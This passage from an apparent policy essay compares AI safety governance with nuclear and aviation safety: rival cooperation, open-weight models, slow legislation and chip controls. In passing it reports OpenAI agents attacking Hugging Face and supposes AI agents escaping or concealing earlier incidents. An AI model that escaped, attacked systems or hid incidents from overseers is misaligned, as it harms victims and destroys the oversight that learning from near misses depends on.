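Safety cooperation between rivals also depends on what they have to reveal. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The study found that complex technologies required more trust because explaining them could expose secrets. By this reasoning, the United States and China could more easily warn each other that an AI agent had escaped than explain how it got out. The News International reports that the United States has proposed an AI emergency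 alert system with China, which would be a sensible place to start.

Shakeel Hashim, in *The AI slowdown is coming*, imagined both countries going further by limiting their models to abilities they could manage safely and raising the limit as safety improved. He accepted that this might seem "hopelessly optimistic". A formal agreement would need some way to check compliance. Another study in Hatz's review argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. For AI, each government would probably also have to fear its own models, because fearing only the other country's models would give it a reason to race.

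### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hatz notes that this kind of release has no direct nuclear parallel. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the public can use abilities close to those of the best models within a few months at most. An inspectorate that covered only frontier developers would therefore control access to a dangerous ability only briefly, though that might be long enough to repair some of the systems at risk.

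If somebody caused a serious accident with a downloadable model, people might lose trust in OpenAI and Google too, but neither company could have inspected that person's safeguards beforehand. The person might have no reputation to protect, no insurer and no board of directors to receive a critical letter. Reactor start-ups that have not joined INPO pose a similar problem, but far more people can use downloadable models, and nobody has a list of who they are.

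The Hugging Face attack is a reason to see open-weight models as a defensive tool as well as a threat. According to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with tools from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but their safety restrictions hindered the work. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to contain OpenAI's agents. A ban on open-weight models would have left Hugging Face without that tool. Developers could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders quick access to less restricted versions of their own models.

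### Time and power

In November 2026, Mowshowitz's weekly roundup *AI #195* covered new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most measures in the SAFE AI draft would not take effect for 18 months. A law that named particular models or abilities could be out of date before it took effect, whereas a rule allowing an engineer to halt a dangerous test would apply equally well to the next model.

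The pace may also increase. After METR published a report that month on how quickly AI was accelerating AI research, several forecasters brought their dates forward, though Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thought the reaction had gone too far. OpenAI has since suggested a way to track the pace. It published figures on how its models had improved at predicting text during their initial training and asked other developers to do the same, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. If outsiders could verify such figures, a law's requirements could tighten automatically when progress sped up, without another vote in Congress.

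Governments have some power over AI despite the speed of software, because the largest models need huge numbers of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling those chips. The need for chips weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck, at least for training the largest models. Controlling chips does little about models that people have already downloaded.

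The United States could therefore enforce rules on its frontier developers if it chose to. Trump suggested further controls in July, but by October The Straits Times described him as vehemently opposed to regulation. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown but said that if AI experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

### Events that would test the comparison

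The comparison would look stronger if one developer reported a harmless escape and others then found and fixed the same fault in their own systems. It would look stronger still if competitors pressed a careless company to stop a training run and did not use the pause to overtake it. Between countries, it would be convincing if a Chinese warning led an American developer to close a safety gap, or an American warning led a Chinese developer to do so, before either country had suffered any damage.

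If a company sped up its own launch while a competitor paused after an accident, that would show that competition influenced the company more than the risk that one developer's accident would hurt them all. A serious attack using a downloaded model would show the limits of what any group of frontier developers can do, especially if the group had identified the danger months earlier but could do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

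The most worrying evidence would be a severe accident with no recognisable smaller incidents of the same kind before it, or one where an AI agent had concealed those earlier incidents. Reporting and inspection could still help with ordinary faults, but developers would have lost their main reason to believe they could learn to handle the worst dangers as airlines did, by studying near misses.
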